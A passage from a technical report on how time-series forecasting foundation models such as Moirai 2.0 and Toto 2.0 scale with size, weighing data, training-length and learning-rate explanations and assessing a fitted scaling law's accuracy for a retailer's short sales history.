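The largest model's CRPS was 2.7% higher than the smallest's. A quantile head is clearly not enough to make a forecaster improve with size.

Liu and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the size of the model and the available data. Their training collection has 295 billion observations, and the larger Toto 2.0 models trained on 17 times as many data points. Training may also have been too short. Moirai 2.0 trains for 100,000 steps of 256 samples each, or 25.6 million samples, which is fewer than the 36 million series in the collection unless a sample packs several series together. Larger models often need longer training. The three larger Toto 2.0 models were still improving after 400,000 steps, when the two smaller ones had stopped. *Revisiting the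 Generic Transformer* likewise found that its quantile forecaster kept improving until the end of pretraining.

The learning rate could also be responsible. The recipe for Moirai 2.0 gives a single value, 0.001, which may have suited only the smallest version if the larger ones used it too. Retraining the largest version for longer, at several learning rates, would distinguish these explanations from a shortage of data.

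None of these results isolates the effect of the output head. Toto 2.0 changed its head, optimiser, training data and decoding together, and although its old mixture head was unstable, other parametric heads might not fail at that size. Training a single Student's t head with the Toto 2.0 recipe at 313 million parameters or more would be a fairer test of whether likelihood training stops scaling.

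### How large the gains from size are

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, estimated the typical effect of size across 21 released models, tested on 23 forecasting tasks. They varied the length of the history and the horizon, and measured R, the MASE relative to a seasonal naive forecast. Their fitted law is

log R = 0.966 + 0.0429 log H − 0.362 log L − 0.00185 log N · log L + 0.0222 (log L)²,

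where H is the number of steps forecast, L the number of past steps the model receives and N its number of parameters in millions.

Parameters appear only in the product log N · log L, so the law implies that larger models gain more from more history. With 4,096 past steps, ten times as many parameters lower the error by about 3.5%. Going from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, the range of Toto 2.0, lowers it by about 9%. More history can lower the error as much with less compute. For a model with 200 million parameters, doubling the history from 1,024 to 2,048 steps lowers the error by about 3.3%. A model of that size stops benefiting from additional history at around 4,300 steps.

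Dai and colleagues tested the law by refitting it without the five Toto 2.0 models and then predicting their errors. Averaged over horizons, the predictions were off by 1.1% with 2,048 steps of history and 1.5% with 4,096. For individual combinations of model, history and horizon, they were off by 11.5% on average, which is more than the total improvement the law predicts from the smallest Toto 2.0 model to the largest. The law is therefore useful for average trends but not for choosing between two models. Across the sizes of Moirai 2.0, it would predict a 4% to 5% fall in error with 1,024 to 4,096 steps of history, but the MASE on GIFT-Eval rose by 2%.

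The law covers only point forecasts, and it comes from tasks with more than 1,000 past observations. The retailer has 156 weeks of history. If the law still holds for such a short history, ten times as many parameters would lower the error by only about 2%.
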